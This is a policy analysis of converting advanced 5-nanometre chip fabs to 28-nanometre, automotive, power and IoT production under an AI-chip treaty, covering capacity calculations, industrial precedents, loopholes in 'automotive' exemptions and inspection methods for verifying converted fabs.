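**Measurement.** Instruments that check the width, alignment and thickness of features at the 5-nanometre node are precise enough for 28 nanometres. The converted line also has fewer steps to check. Hassoun and colleagues assume that a fab inspects every lot (a bundle of 25 wafers) at about half of its lithography measurement steps and only a sample of lots at the rest.

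### Why the process must be rebuilt

Even if a converted fab keeps its machines, it needs a different process. A 28-nanometre transistor is planar, meaning that current runs through flat silicon beneath the gate that switches the current on and off. TSMC switched to FinFETs with its 16-nanometre process. In a FinFET, current runs through a thin upright fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it. FinFETs require a more complex process than planar transistors (EE Journal, 2014). Conversion therefore removes steps, such as cutting the fins and filling the gaps between them, but the remaining steps have to produce a planar transistor instead.

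Neighbouring gates are also farther apart: 120 nanometres on the chip that TechInsights examined, against 51 nanometres in TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to Patel and Ahmad. An etching recipe specifies gases, pressure, power and time, and one that works for narrow, closely packed trenches would cut the wider and differently shaped openings at 28 nanometres to the wrong depth or profile. Engineers would have to retune such recipes throughout the process and check that the steps still worked together.

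Advanced and mature chips share some materials but use them in different parts of the transistor. Chipmakers add germanium to silicon to speed up one type of transistor. WikiChip Fuse believes that TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses silicon-germanium in the channel, the part that the gate controls, with around 37% germanium. TSMC's 28-nanometre process for mobile chips uses it on either side of the channel, with around 30% germanium, according to TechInsights. The same kind of deposition chamber could probably grow both films, but it would need a different recipe for each.

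The choice of 28-nanometre process also affects how much advanced equipment a converted fab can justify keeping. Most versions have metal gates, as FinFETs do. To make these, the fab builds a dummy gate from polysilicon, completes the hottest steps, then replaces the dummy with metal over a special insulator. TSMC also developed a low-power version, 28LP, with conventional polysilicon gates that stay in place, according to TechInsights. A converted fab that made only 28LP chips would not need the machines that deposit the special insulator and the gate metals, and an agreement could require the owner to remove them. The owner might object that customers wanted the faster versions.

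*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), a paper on scheduling work in fabs, reports that products of the same technology share around 90% of their process flow and products of different technologies around 50%, which gives a rough idea of how much would change. Even the shared half may need new settings, since two processes can both have a cleaning step at the same point but run it differently.

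Every product also needs new masks. Masks for a 5-nanometre chip can't be used on a 28-nanometre line, and a customer whose chips TSMC already makes at 28 nanometres could reuse its masks only if the converted fab closely matched the existing process. *Photomasks* (Baas) records that in 2016 Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, put the cost of a mask set at about $2 million for 28 nanometres and $8 million to $10 million for 7 nanometres. One set is therefore affordable, but a mature-node fab needs many because it makes many products. *DUV 產品和商業機會* (Boom, 2024), a presentation to ASML's investors, compared a customer's mainstream fab making 1,500 products with an advanced one making 40.

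TSMC could draw on its own 28-nanometre process, but an owner that had never run such a process would have to license or develop one. Chips that handle high voltages need extra steps and sometimes machines that neither a 5-nanometre fab nor an ordinary 28-nanometre line has.

### Calculating the output

The number of mature-node wafers that a converted fab can make is set by whichever group of machines runs out first:

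M = min over g of (A_g / n_g)

Here A_g is the number of wafer passes machine group g can perform in a month, and n_g is the number of passes each wafer needs from it. A_g equals the number of machines times the wafers each can process per hour times the hours each runs per month. An EUV scanner that handles 160 wafers an hour and runs 84% of the time performs about 98,000 passes a month. The speed and running time are from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

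A fab with the capacity TSMC first announced for Arizona would make 20,000 5-nanometre wafers a month. By Jones's figures, each wafer needs 70 passes, 15 of them EUV and 55 DUV. The split of the 55 between immersion and dry scanners has to be estimated. Patel and colleagues put the 7-nanometre process of SMIC, a large Chinese foundry, at over 60 layers, of which about 40 are critical and need good immersion scanners, leaving about 20 for simpler machines. If TSMC's 5-nanometre process also has 20 dry passes, it has 35 immersion passes.

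Suppose the fab has exactly the machines it needs. Each month they can perform 300,000 EUV passes, 700,000 immersion passes and 400,000 dry passes. For the 28-nanometre wafer, assume 15 of the 44 masks need immersion and the other 29 can go through dry scanners. No published count of this split was available, so the calculation below also tests other values. For etching, deposition, polishing and cleaning, assume the work is proportional to the number of masks.

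| Machine group | Capacity in 5 nm wafers' work | Work per 28 nm wafer | Most 28 nm wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 300,000 passes | None | No limit, because none are needed |
| Immersion DUV scanners | 700,000 passes | 15 passes | 46,700 |
| Dry DUV scanners | 400,000 passes | 29 passes | 13,800 |
| Etching, deposition, polishing and cleaning | 20,000 wafers of 70 masks | 44 masks | 31,800 |

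Dry scanners would limit the fab to 13,800 wafers a month, about 30% below its original output. Its immersion scanners would be in use less than a third of the time.

Buying a few dry scanners would solve the problem. Boom reported that one of ASML's newer dry models handles more than 5,200 wafers a day, or about 156,000 a month. To return to 20,000 wafers, the fab would need another 180,000 passes a month, which would take two more scanners. About four would raise output to 31,800 wafers, where etching and the other machine groups would become the limit. Each new scanner also needs a unit that coats wafers with light-sensitive material and develops the exposed pattern. The fab might adapt the units that had served its EUV scanners.

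The owner could instead move some of the coarse layers to the idle immersion scanners. This would be expensive for such simple work, and each transferred layer would need a new light-sensitive coating and probably a new mask. But if the work could be divided freely between the two kinds of DUV scanner, their combined 1.1 million passes would be enough for 25,000 wafers a month, and the owner would not have to buy a scanner.

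Dry scanners run short as long as they print more than 16 of the 44 layers. That seems likely because the implant masks and upper wiring are coarse, although 28 nanometres has enough fine layers to make the exact number uncertain. If WikiChip Fuse's higher mask count for 5 nanometres is right, the original fab would have more DUV scanners, and the combined limit would rise from 25,000 to 30,000 wafers. If implanters were scarcer than dry scanners, the fab would have to buy implanters first.

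Making more products would lower all the scanner figures. A scanner running at 300 wafers an hour exposes a 25-wafer lot in five minutes. In the model by Hassoun and colleagues, changing the mask takes 5 to 20 minutes, so a scanner that switched products after every lot would lose at least half its output. An advanced fab with 40 products can run many lots in a row with the same mask, but a fab with 1,500 products has fewer chances to do so and would need more scanners for the same number of wafers.

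Lithography seems to matter so much here because Hassoun and colleagues designed their model fab so that scanners would limit its output. The seven busiest types of machine were all used in lithography and ran at 93% to 98.5% of capacity. The other groups had some spare capacity, so the 31,800 in the table is perhaps a little low.

### Machines to add, remove and watch

The calculation sorts the equipment into three lists. The quantities are for the 20,000-wafer fab after it is converted to 28 nanometres with the same monthly output.

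| List | Machines | Quantity in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Needed by the converted line and in short supply | Dry DUV scanners, possibly ion implanters | Two more scanners, and more if the fab makes many products |
| Useless to the converted line and removable | EUV scanners and the instruments that inspect their masks | At least four scanners |
| Usable for both kinds of chip | Immersion scanners and most machines for etching, deposition, polishing, cleaning and measurement | About five immersion scanners, of which the line needs two |

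The count of EUV scanners is a minimum. The fab's 300,000 EUV passes are slightly more than three scanners could perform at the speed assumed above, and real machines may be slower. Jones had heard that Samsung's EUV process used a much higher dose of light than TSMC's, which cut the number of wafers per hour by more than half.

Removing the EUV scanners would be the clearest step an agreement could require. It would not reduce the converted line's output, and the fab could not return to its old 5-nanometre process without new machines. It would not prevent all advanced production, because SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners alone. The conversion would therefore be reversible mainly because of the machines that can make both mature and advanced chips. The more of them the fab keeps, the less its owner would have to buy and install to resume advanced production.

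There is evidence that companies can move such machines between nodes in either direction. In April 2026 C.C. Wei described "flexible capacity support among N7, N5, and N3 nodes" at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ups revenue guidance and CapEx, buoyed by 'multiyear AI megatrend'* (2026). N7, N5 and N3 are TSMC's 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. This flexibility does not extend to 28 nanometres, which uses a different type of transistor. Patel and colleagues alleged that SMIC had bought machines for 28-nanometre production and diverted them to 7 nanometres, which is closer to reconversion. If they were right, equipment with a legitimate mature-node purpose has already been used to make advanced chips, despite rules meant to prevent it.

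An agreement could reduce the risk by limiting the number of shared machines as well as their type. In the example, 20,000 mature-node wafers need 300,000 immersion passes a month. At Boom's figure of about 5,000 wafers a day for a well-run immersion scanner, two machines could do this, and a third could cover breakdowns and maintenance. The owner could give up the other two of its five. Even if the EUV scanners came back, the remaining three immersion scanners could support only about 12,900 5-nanometre wafers a month, about 40% fewer than all five. The fab could also lose about a third of its etching and deposition capacity and still make 20,000 mature-node wafers a month.

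The owner would have a commercial argument for keeping every machine. With four more dry scanners, the fab could make 31,800 mature-node wafers a month and use nearly all its etching and deposition machines, so inspectors could no longer call them surplus. Keeping all the immersion scanners would be harder to justify, since the line would still need only about 480,000 of the 700,000 passes they can make each month, but the owner could move coarse layers onto them and buy fewer dry scanners. The agreement would therefore have to fix the converted fab's output and which scanners print which layers before inspectors could determine which machines were surplus.

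## Converting lines to automotive, power and IoT chips

The calculation for the 20,000-wafer fab assumed a plain 28-nanometre logic chip, but most buyers of mature-node chips want something more specialised. Chips for power electronics, cars and connected devices (the Internet of Things, or IoT) each need manufacturing steps that a 5-nanometre line lacks. Power chips are the furthest from what an advanced logic fab does and IoT chips the closest, so an owner would keep the most equipment by converting to IoT chips. The other parties to an agreement would probably prefer power chips, because the owner would then have to replace more equipment before making AI accelerators again.

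### Power chips

A power chip is a switch for large currents or high voltages. Electric cars rely on a type called the insulated-gate bipolar transistor (IGBT). It works inside the inverter, which turns direct current from the battery into alternating current for the motor (Denso, 2023). Simpler switches called power MOSFETs do similar work at lower voltages, for instance in chargers.

In a 5-nanometre chip, current runs sideways through fins at the surface, and the silicon underneath only supports them. In an IGBT, current runs from the front of the chip to the back. When the switch is off, the silicon in between has to block the full voltage. Engineers allow roughly one micrometre of lightly doped silicon (silicon with few added impurities) for every 10 volts:

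d ≈ V / 10

where d is the thickness in micrometres and V the voltage the chip must block. A 100-volt switch needs about 10 micrometres. A 1,200-volt IGBT, the kind that suits an 800-volt car battery, needs about 120.

For lower voltages, the fab or its wafer supplier grows this layer as a crystalline film on a highly conductive wafer. Advanced fabs also grow crystalline films, but only tens of nanometres thick. The lower-voltage film is more than a hundred times thicker, so it needs reactors that grow silicon much faster.

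In an IGBT, the wafer itself usually serves as the layer that blocks the voltage. Any silicon beyond what the voltage requires adds resistance and wastes power, so the fab grinds the wafer down from the back. For a 1,200-volt chip, it removes about 650 of a 12-inch wafer's original 775 or so micrometres. It then implants atoms into the new back surface, heats it and coats it with metal. Wafers this thin bend and break easily, so the fab either mounts them on a carrier or leaves a thick rim around the edge, and it needs handling equipment designed for them. A 5-nanometre fab keeps its wafers at full thickness and leaves the thinning to the packaging plant, so a converted fab would have to buy nearly all the equipment for processing the back of the wafer.

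Modern IGBTs also have gates in trenches several micrometres deep, whereas the fins in an advanced chip are about 50 nanometres high. Etching machines built to shape fins are precise but slow, and many would be impractical for cuts a hundred times as deep.

Lithography is much easier for power switches because their features are typically hundreds of nanometres wide, and dry scanners can print them. An agreement that limited a converted fab to power switches could require the owner to remove not only the EUV scanners but also the immersion scanners, which would prevent it from using them to make 7-nanometre chips, as SMIC did. The owner would lose more equipment and have to buy more.

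Power management chips, which supply each part of a device with the right voltage, are a compromise choice for a converted line. Many use a process called BCD, which combines precise analog transistors, ordinary logic and high-voltage switches on one chip. onsemi (2024), an American maker of power and sensor chips, uses a 65-nanometre version that handles 1 to 90 volts and works at up to 175 °C. Current in these chips mostly flows near the surface, so the fab does not need to thin the wafers as much. Chipmakers generally adopted immersion lithography at around 45 nanometres, so a 65-nanometre BCD line can do without it too.

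### Automotive controllers

A microcontroller is a small computer on one chip. A car contains dozens, which do jobs like braking, operating the windows and monitoring the battery. Each one stores its program in flash memory on the same chip, so it can start as soon as the driver turns the car on.

Flash stores a bit as electric charge trapped inside an insulator. Pushing the charge in or out takes around 10 volts, while logic transistors at 28 nanometres run at about 1 volt. The process therefore has to make memory cells and high-voltage transistors with thick insulation, without damaging the logic beside them. The extra steps typically add around ten masks. If the 28-nanometre wafer in the earlier calculation needed 54 masks instead of 44, the etching, deposition and similar machines could process about 25,900 wafers a month instead of 31,800.

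Conventional flash is also hard to combine with the metal gates that most 28-nanometre processes use, and harder still with FinFETs. Several foundries offer other kinds of memory that sit in the wiring above the transistors and disturb the logic less. An advanced logic fab normally makes neither. Adding the wiring-level memory would require fewer changes, but the fab would need to deposit unfamiliar materials.

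Carmakers want evidence that a working microcontroller will last. The usual standard is AEC-Q100, a set of stress tests from the Automotive Electronics Council, an industry body. In one of the main tests, 77 chips from each of three production lots run for 1,000 hours at their highest rated temperature, and none may fail. Other tests expose chips to humidity and to repeated heating and cooling. The chipmaker does the testing itself, and the council issues no certificates.

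If none of the 231 chips fails, the maker can be 90% confident that fewer than about 1% of its chips would fail the same test. Heat speeds up ageing, so the failure rate in a car should be far lower. But a carmaker that fits hundreds of chips to each vehicle needs more assurance. Its suppliers must document how they control their manufacturing process, submit sample parts for approval and report later changes. Fabs also seek certification under IATF 16949, the car industry's quality-management standard. The Taiwanese foundry United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) holds this certification for all 12 of its fabs, according to Denso.

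Qualification results apply only to one chip made by one process in one fab. If the owner of a converted fab took over a chip that TSMC already makes elsewhere, much of the testing would have to be repeated. The 1,000-hour test takes six weeks, but the wafers must first be processed and the chips packaged. Even without failures, qualification would probably take about half a year, and customers would then have to approve the chip. A new chip takes longer. In Financial Express' *Renesas chip venture enters optimisation phase*, an executive of the Japanese chipmaker Renesas says that going from design to production usually takes about two years.

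This delay would be expensive for the owner at first but could later help keep the fab converted. Customers that had spent a year approving a brake controller could not easily buy it elsewhere, so they would object if the owner stopped making it.

### IoT chips

Chips for connected devices usually combine a small processor, memory and a radio for Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a similar standard. A door sensor, for example, sleeps most of the time and wakes for a few milliseconds to send a message. A typical coin battery holds about 220 milliamp-hours, so a device that must run on one for ten years can draw only 2.5 microamps on average, including transmissions.

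A chip in sleep mode therefore has to leak very little current. A transistor that is switched off still lets some current through, and fast transistors generally leak more. Foundries reduce the leakage with longer gates, thicker gate insulation and transistors that need a higher voltage to switch on. TSMC designed 28LP, its low-power process with polysilicon gates, for products that need low leakage. A fab already equipped for 28-nanometre logic can make such transistors mostly by changing its recipes and masks.

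The radio needs components that a digital chip has little use for, including coils and accurate capacitors. The coils are spirals of thick metal, because thin wires would lose too much of the signal. Some antenna switches require special wafers with a layer of insulator beneath the transistors, and the fab can buy these wafers from a supplier. All of this is close to what an advanced fab already does, since FinFET chips also have thick upper wiring and TSMC offers radio versions of its 6-nanometre process.

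An advanced fab could switch to IoT chips faster than to automotive or power chips. But it would also keep more machines that it could use for advanced chips again, especially if the owner insisted on making the IoT chips at 28 or 22 nanometres and kept its immersion scanners.

### Four industrial conversions

Chip companies have changed what their plants make many times, for commercial reasons. Four recent cases involve the products that a treaty would permit.

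| Plant | Earlier production | New production | Time to first output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehi, Utah | Micron's 3D XPoint memory | Analog and embedded chips at 65 and 45 nm | About 17 months from the agreement, one year from the purchase |
| East Fishkill, New York | Logic down to 14 nm for IBM and others | Power, analog and image-sensor chips, including 65 and 40 nm processes | First wafers planned 8 to 20 months after the agreement, full control after 44 |
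| Kofu, Japan | Chips on 150 and 200 mm wafers | Power chips on 300 mm wafers | Opened 23 months after the decision, mass production then postponed |
| Kuwana, in Mie, Japan | Logic at 40 nm and coarser | IGBTs on an added line | About 12 months from the agreement |

Lehi was a fairly advanced plant, but it made memory, not logic. Micron, an American chipmaker, produced 3D XPoint there, a memory that was faster than flash and kept its data without power. In March 2021 Micron decided to stop making 3D XPoint and sell the plant, and in June it agreed to sell to Texas Instruments, as Reuters' *Texas Instruments to buy Micron's Utah factory for $900 million* (2021) reported. The sale had closed by late October, according to Evertiq's *TI is now the owner of a 300mm fab in Utah* (2021).

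Micron's sale of its Lehi, Utah fab to Texas Instruments did not include all the tools and other assets there. Micron (2021) put the total value of the deal at $1.5 billion, including about $600 million for assets that it expected to sell to others or move to its own plants. It also took an impairment charge of about $435 million. Texas Instruments received no licence for 3D XPoint, according to SemiAnalysis' *Micron Sells 3D X-Point Lehi, Utah Fab to Texas Instruments For $1.5B*, and brought its own processes instead.

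Converting Micron's fab in Lehi, Utah was quick but expensive. Texas Instruments' *TI to acquire Micron 300-mm semiconductor factory* (2021) gives the expected cost of the underused plant as about $75 million a quarter in 2022, or roughly $300 million before the first revenue in early 2023. The company's *TI's latest 300-millimeter wafer fab in Lehi, Utah, begins production* (2022) reports that production had started by 6 December 2022 and puts the total investment at $3 billion to $4 billion "over time". Most of that money had not yet been spent when the first wafers came out, so the one-year conversion time applies to an early line and not a full fab.

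East Fishkill is the closest precedent for converting an advanced logic fab. IBM opened the campus in 1963 and announced the sale of its chip plant there to GlobalFoundries in 2014, according to Hudson Valley Press' *Onsemi’s Largest U.S. Chip Manufacturing Facility*. Under GlobalFoundries, the plant made processors for IBM's mainframes on a 14-nanometre FinFET process, only a generation or two behind the leading edge.

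The buyer was ON Semiconductor, now called onsemi. Under the terms announced in April (ON Semiconductor and GlobalFoundries, 2019), it paid $100 million at signing and owed another $330 million at the end of 2022. Until then, GlobalFoundries ran the plant, made wafers for the buyer and moved its own processes to three other sites. ON Semiconductor also received a licence for GlobalFoundries' 45- and 65-nanometre processes and help adapting its own processes from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. It pledged to invest $720 million over ten years, according to Electronic Design's *ON Semiconductor buys GlobalFoundries' NY 300mm plant for $430M; will invest $720M* (2019).

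onsemi (2023) took full control on 31 December 2022 and kept more than 1,000 jobs. At the opening ceremony Senator Chuck Schumer put the company's commitment at $1.3 billion, well above the original pledge. The product range grew slowly after that. The plant is the manufacturing site for onsemi's 65-nanometre BCD process, and onsemi (2024) describes it as already qualified for automotive work. But onsemi released only one or two products on that process in 2024 and about as many in 2025, before more than 20 in 2026, a company representative told Power Systems Design. The plant also makes power switches and image sensors, so these numbers do not measure its whole output. They do show that a qualified plant can wait years for a full catalogue of products.

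ON Semiconductor expected its first wafers in 2020, so the old and new owners could both have been producing in the same building for two to three years before the handover. That suited both companies, but under a treaty it would carry the same risk as the spinning cascades at Fordow.

Renesas's Kofu plant had not been a leading-edge fab in recent times. Renesas closed its 150 and 200 mm lines there in October 2014 and decided in May 2022 to reopen the plant to make power chips on 300 mm wafers (Renesas 2024). It put the new line in a remaining building, with a new clean room and new machines (Just Auto, *Renesas to revive factory as chip fab*). The factory opened in April 2024, and Renesas planned mass production of IGBTs for 2025. Demand for electric cars then fell short of expectations, and Renesas postponed production without giving a new date, according to DIGITIMES. By June 2025 it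 had also cancelled its silicon carbide power chips at another plant (Chiang and Hsiao), though it planned to keep making silicon power chips in Yamanashi, the prefecture where Kofu is. A converted fab could likewise be ready on time but lack demand for its chips.

The fourth plant was only partly converted. Fujitsu built the fab in Mie prefecture for logic chips in the 2000s, and UMC took it over in 2019. In April 2022 Denso and UMC's Japanese subsidiary agreed to install an IGBT line there, with support from Japan's economy ministry (Denso, 2022). Denso supplied the transistor design and the process, and UMC's subsidiary contributed its experience of making chips on 300 mm wafers. After trial production and reliability tests, they shipped the first chips on 10 May 2023 and aimed for 10,000 wafers a month by 2025. The line started quickly largely because Denso already made IGBTs and was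 also the customer.

No company is known to have converted a 5- or 3-nanometre fab in this way. TSMC began 5-nanometre production only in 2020, and demand since then has left owners of these fabs with no reason to convert them. None of the four plants made chips at 7 nanometres or finer, or had to replace a process built around EUV. They are also a favourable sample, since each company chose its plant, product and date expecting a profit. An owner converting under a treaty might have less suitable equipment and no customer waiting.

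In all of these cases, a company with an established product brought or bought the process. A converted fab without its own process could license one from a foundry. In February 2026, GlobalFoundries agreed to make some of Renesas's microcontrollers and power chips, and the two companies are considering transferring GlobalFoundries' processes to Renesas's own fabs in Japan, according to Evertiq's *GF and Renesas deepen US chip production partnership* (2026).

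### Conversion compared with a new mature fab

Texas Instruments allows a rare comparison between converting a fab and building one, because it is also building new fabs for the same kind of chip. At its converted plant in Lehi, production started about a year after the purchase. The company's first new fab in Sherman, Texas, took three and a half years from breaking ground to delivering chips (Texas Instruments, *The future starts with the first*). Texas Instruments also planned a new $11 billion fab beside the Lehi plant, and both were to start at 65 and 45 nanometres (Wilson, 2023, *Amid an Uncertain US Fab Market, TI Announces 300mm Wafer Fab*). The company expected to begin construction of the new fab in the second half of 2023 and production in 2026 at the earliest (Texas Instruments, 2023).

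Based on planned totals, converting the Lehi plant costs Texas Instruments between a third and three-fifths as much per square foot as building new fabs. Texas Instruments' *Sherman, Texas* gives $40 billion for four fabs with 1.3 million square feet of clean room, or about $31,000 per square foot. The converted Lehi plant has more than 275,000 square feet, so its total of $3 billion to $4 billion comes to between $11,000 and $15,000 per square foot. If that total excludes the $900 million purchase price, the upper figure rises to about $18,000. The fabs may also differ in how much they can produce per square foot.

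Renesas spent about 90 billion yen ($587 million) and a year refitting its Kofu fab, whereas a new fab would have taken several years and cost hundreds of billions of yen, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Renesas reopens previously shuttered Japanese chip fab*, citing Nikkei Asia. Renesas had to buy the machines, so it must have saved mainly on the site and the building.

Conversion reuses the shell, the clean room and the systems that supply pure gases, pure water and filtered air. Building a new fab takes two to five years and requires specialised workers to install all of these, an onsemi executive told a US Senate committee (Janis, 2024, *Written Testimony of Shannon M. Janis*). Conversion also keeps the staff, who know the building and the machines. For example, Texas Instruments offered a job to everyone at Lehi.

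But these savings are a small part of the original investment in an advanced fab. Patel and Ahmad estimate that equipment accounts for about 80% of the initial cost, and the building and its utilities presumably make up most of the rest. How much of the equipment the owner could reuse depends on the new product. A line for 28-nanometre IoT chips could use most of the machine types, but fewer of each. A line for power switches would also have no use for the immersion scanners and many of the etching machines, and the owner would have to buy grinding and back-side equipment.

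Conversion would also waste the accuracy of the advanced machines. A scanner that can align layers to within a few nanometres is no more useful for making power chips than an old one. Micron could recover some of its costs at Lehi because other chipmakers wanted its tools. But under a limit on AI chips, many owners would try to sell surplus advanced equipment at once, and inspectors would have to approve the buyers.

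### Why "automotive" is not a safe category

Automotive chips range from window controllers to driver-assistance processors that can steer the car. Driver-assistance processors run neural networks on camera images, using the same sort of matrix-multiplication circuits as an accelerator, and the newest ones are made on advanced nodes. Renesas, which makes the power chips and microcontrollers described above, announced a 3-nanometre car processor in 2024 that can perform up to 400 trillion AI operations a second. Nvidia's Drive Thor, made on one of TSMC's 4-nanometre processes, is rated at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with roughly 2,000 trillion for the H100 data-centre chip.

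Thor has a clear weakness as a substitute because its ordinary low-power memory delivers about 270 gigabytes a second, compared with more than 3,000 for the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A cluster of Thor chips would often be waiting for data, particularly when training a large model, though it could still run smaller models well. An inspector who identified AI chips by their HBM would miss Thor.

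Some chips are designed for both cars and data centres. Tesla has designed its own driver-assistance processors since 2019, when it introduced a 14-nanometre chip made by Samsung. It had a separate project, Dojo, to design chips for training AI models. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make a later Tesla processor, AI6, in Texas. The next month Tesla disbanded the Dojo team. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argued that the company should not split its resources between two designs, and said that AI5 and AI6 would be very good at running models and reasonably good at training them. He suggested that many AI6 chips on a single board could replace Dojo. Tesla often revises its chip plans, but a treaty that exempted "automotive" chips would exempt AI6, and Tesla could decide after manufacture whether to put a given chip in a car or a data centre.

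An exemption like that could also make conversion meaningless. TSMC sells automotive versions of its 5- and 3-nanometre processes, so an owner could make car processors in an advanced fab, claim to have converted it and keep every machine.

Sorting chips by customer can also block chips that should be permitted. AI data centres are among the markets for onsemi's 65-nanometre power and analog chips. According to Jiji Press's *Renesas to Buy Sharp Plant in Central Japan* (2026), Renesas plans to buy an idle display factory for around 70 billion yen and make semiconductors for AI there, though it says it has not made a final decision. The report does not specify the type of chip. Since Renesas supplies data-centre hardware, they may well be power chips, which perform no AI calculations. If so, a ban on "chips for AI" would block them, even though a list of permitted "power chips" would allow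 them.

A limit on the manufacturing process is a better starting point. If converted fabs could use only planar transistors at 28 nanometres or coarser, they could not make any of the car processors named above. They could still make less capable AI chips. Google built its first Tensor Processing Unit, an accelerator for its own data centres, on a 28-nanometre process in 2015. It could run models but not train them. It performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so matching one H100 on that measure would take about 22 of these chips and more than twice the electricity.

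The agreement would therefore need a performance limit as well. It could not ban AI circuits, because they are spreading into ordinary controllers. A Renesas executive told Financial Express that the company is adding them to its products before it knows what customers will use them for. One of its microcontrollers performs about 0.26 trillion AI operations a second, so almost 8,000 would be needed to match an H100. A limit of a few trillion operations a second per chip would allow such controllers and exclude Google's 2015 design and every driver-assistance processor mentioned here.

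## How inspectors could check a converted fab

An agreement might limit a converted fab to planar transistors at 28 nanometres or coarser and cap the AI performance of its chips. Inspectors would have to tell permitted wafers from forbidden ones, which look alike and pass through many of the same machines. Every available check has gaps, so inspectors would need several, starting before the first wafer arrives.

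Researchers disagree about how ready the methods are. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a "high" feasibility rating to continuous fab monitoring by inspectors, with cameras, staff interviews and stock audits, and think it would take less than a year to set up. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 2001 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. A year later, Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, rated inspections of working fabs only "medium". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable today but labour-intensive.

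### Declared machines and the floor plan

Inspectors would begin with the owner's list of machines and a plan of the building. At nuclear plants, the IAEA compares the building with its design drawings. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) suggests doing the same at fabs to find secret rooms, and also searching for undeclared machines. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the floor area and the number of lithography machines set an upper limit on output.

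Inspectors can miss a forbidden use even with a correct equipment list, because many machines work at both old and new nodes. In December 2024, US export officials created two control categories, 3B993 and 3B994, for equipment that helps to make advanced chips but also has legitimate uses at older nodes, according to Alston & Bird (2024). One of them covers ion implanters, which a converted fab may have to buy. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Ball (2025) called immersion DUV scanners perhaps the best example of equipment with both uses that export controls do not restrict enough.

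Chipmakers can also upgrade machines after installation. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* reports that Chinese companies did this with immersion scanners they had bought legally, and used them to make chips that had previously required EUV. Inspectors would therefore have to record each scanner's model, alignment system, wafer stage and software version, and check them again on later visits.

A competitor could use an equipment list to work out a fab's capacity, bottlenecks and suppliers. To limit this risk, inspectors could keep the list on site and report only differences between the list and the equipment they find.

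### A site larger than one building

A floor plan of a converted fab is of little use to inspectors if wafers can leave the building. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article, describes two SMIC fabs connected by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. One fab makes advanced logic for AI chips and is on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations to which suppliers' sales are restricted. The other officially runs only older processes, so it can import equipment that works for both older and advanced ones. The article argues that the two clean rooms operate as one fab, and that the restricted line can use the unrestricted line's machines.

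Patel and his co-authors infer the sharing from the bridge, which would make it easy to move advanced wafers across, but they offer no direct evidence that any crossed. They also describe simpler methods, such as delivering machines to a warehouse and moving them later to any fab. In Shenzhen, a start-up called Pengjin was building a clean room across the street from a chipmaker on the Entity List.

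US officials responded in December 2024. Exporters must now treat a building physically connected to an advanced fab as part of the same facility, unless a government advisory opinion resolves the question, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The rule covers buildings joined by a bridge, but not a separate fab across the street or one reached by lorry.

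A treaty should therefore define the inspected site by where wafers and machines can easily be moved, including connected buildings, the owner's warehouses and its other fabs nearby. Inspectors would also have to check incoming deliveries, because a converted fab could finish AI wafers whose transistors were made at another fab. The upper wiring of an advanced chip is coarse enough for some mature lines to produce. If all permitted production had to start from blank wafers, a delivery of half-finished ones would be suspicious in itself.

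### Seals and cameras

The owner may have to send its EUV scanners away and leave other machines idle in the building. The IAEA protects nuclear material with tamper-evident seals, each with its own identifier, and checked 25,000 of them in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. On an idle scanner, inspectors could seal the port where wafers enter, the main power switch and the gas supply. If the seals were still intact, inspectors would know that nobody had used the machine since their last visit.

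Inspectors who confirmed that a scanner was idle would still not know how quickly somebody could restart it. A scanner's optics need clean air and a stable temperature even when the machine is idle, so the owner would have a fair argument for keeping it powered. Like the centrifuges that Iran kept spinning without uranium, a powered scanner would be easier to restart than one that had been switched off.

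Between visits, cameras would record anyone opening a sealed machine or wheeling one out. They could not show what a working machine was doing, because wafers travel in closed carriers and are processed in closed chambers. A camera with a wide view would also record the layout, the pace of production and how engineers maintain the equipment. Inspectors could avoid this by pointing the cameras only at the sealed machines and the exits. Wasil and colleagues describe similar limits on access as a way to protect trade secrets.

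### Masks and chip designs

A fab cannot make a chip without a set of masks for it. Inspectors could register every mask in the building and compare the register with the scanners' logs of loaded masks. They could also measure the mask patterns, which are typically four times the size of the image on the wafer. The spacing of the finest lines is a clue to the node.

Multi-patterning makes the fineness of a mask's pattern an unreliable clue. When a fab splits a fine layer between two masks, the pattern on each may be no finer than on a 28-nanometre mask. In another version, the fab prints coarse lines, grows a thin wall on each side of every line and uses the walls as the pattern, which doubles the number of lines without a second fine mask. Inspectors would therefore also need to count the masks for each product, since a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV needs nearly twice as many as a 28-nanometre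 one.

Inspectors could also check designs before anyone makes a mask. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes working with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, and with the foundries that issue process design kits. These kits contain the rules and component models a designer needs for a particular fab's process. An agreement could allow a converted fab to issue kits only for permitted processes. Inspectors could estimate a chip's performance from its design, which they could not do from line spacing alone.

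Masks and design files are probably the most sensitive items in the fab, because together they contain a customer's entire circuit. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine designs under strict information security. Inspectors who measured only line spacing would see far less of the circuit, but they could miss an AI accelerator designed for the permitted 28-nanometre process. They would also miss any mask the owner kept off the register, unless they could trust the scanner's log.

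### Records of wafer starts

A wafer start is the entry of a blank wafer into production. From then on the fab's software records the route of each lot through the machines, and over any period the totals should balance:

starts = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers

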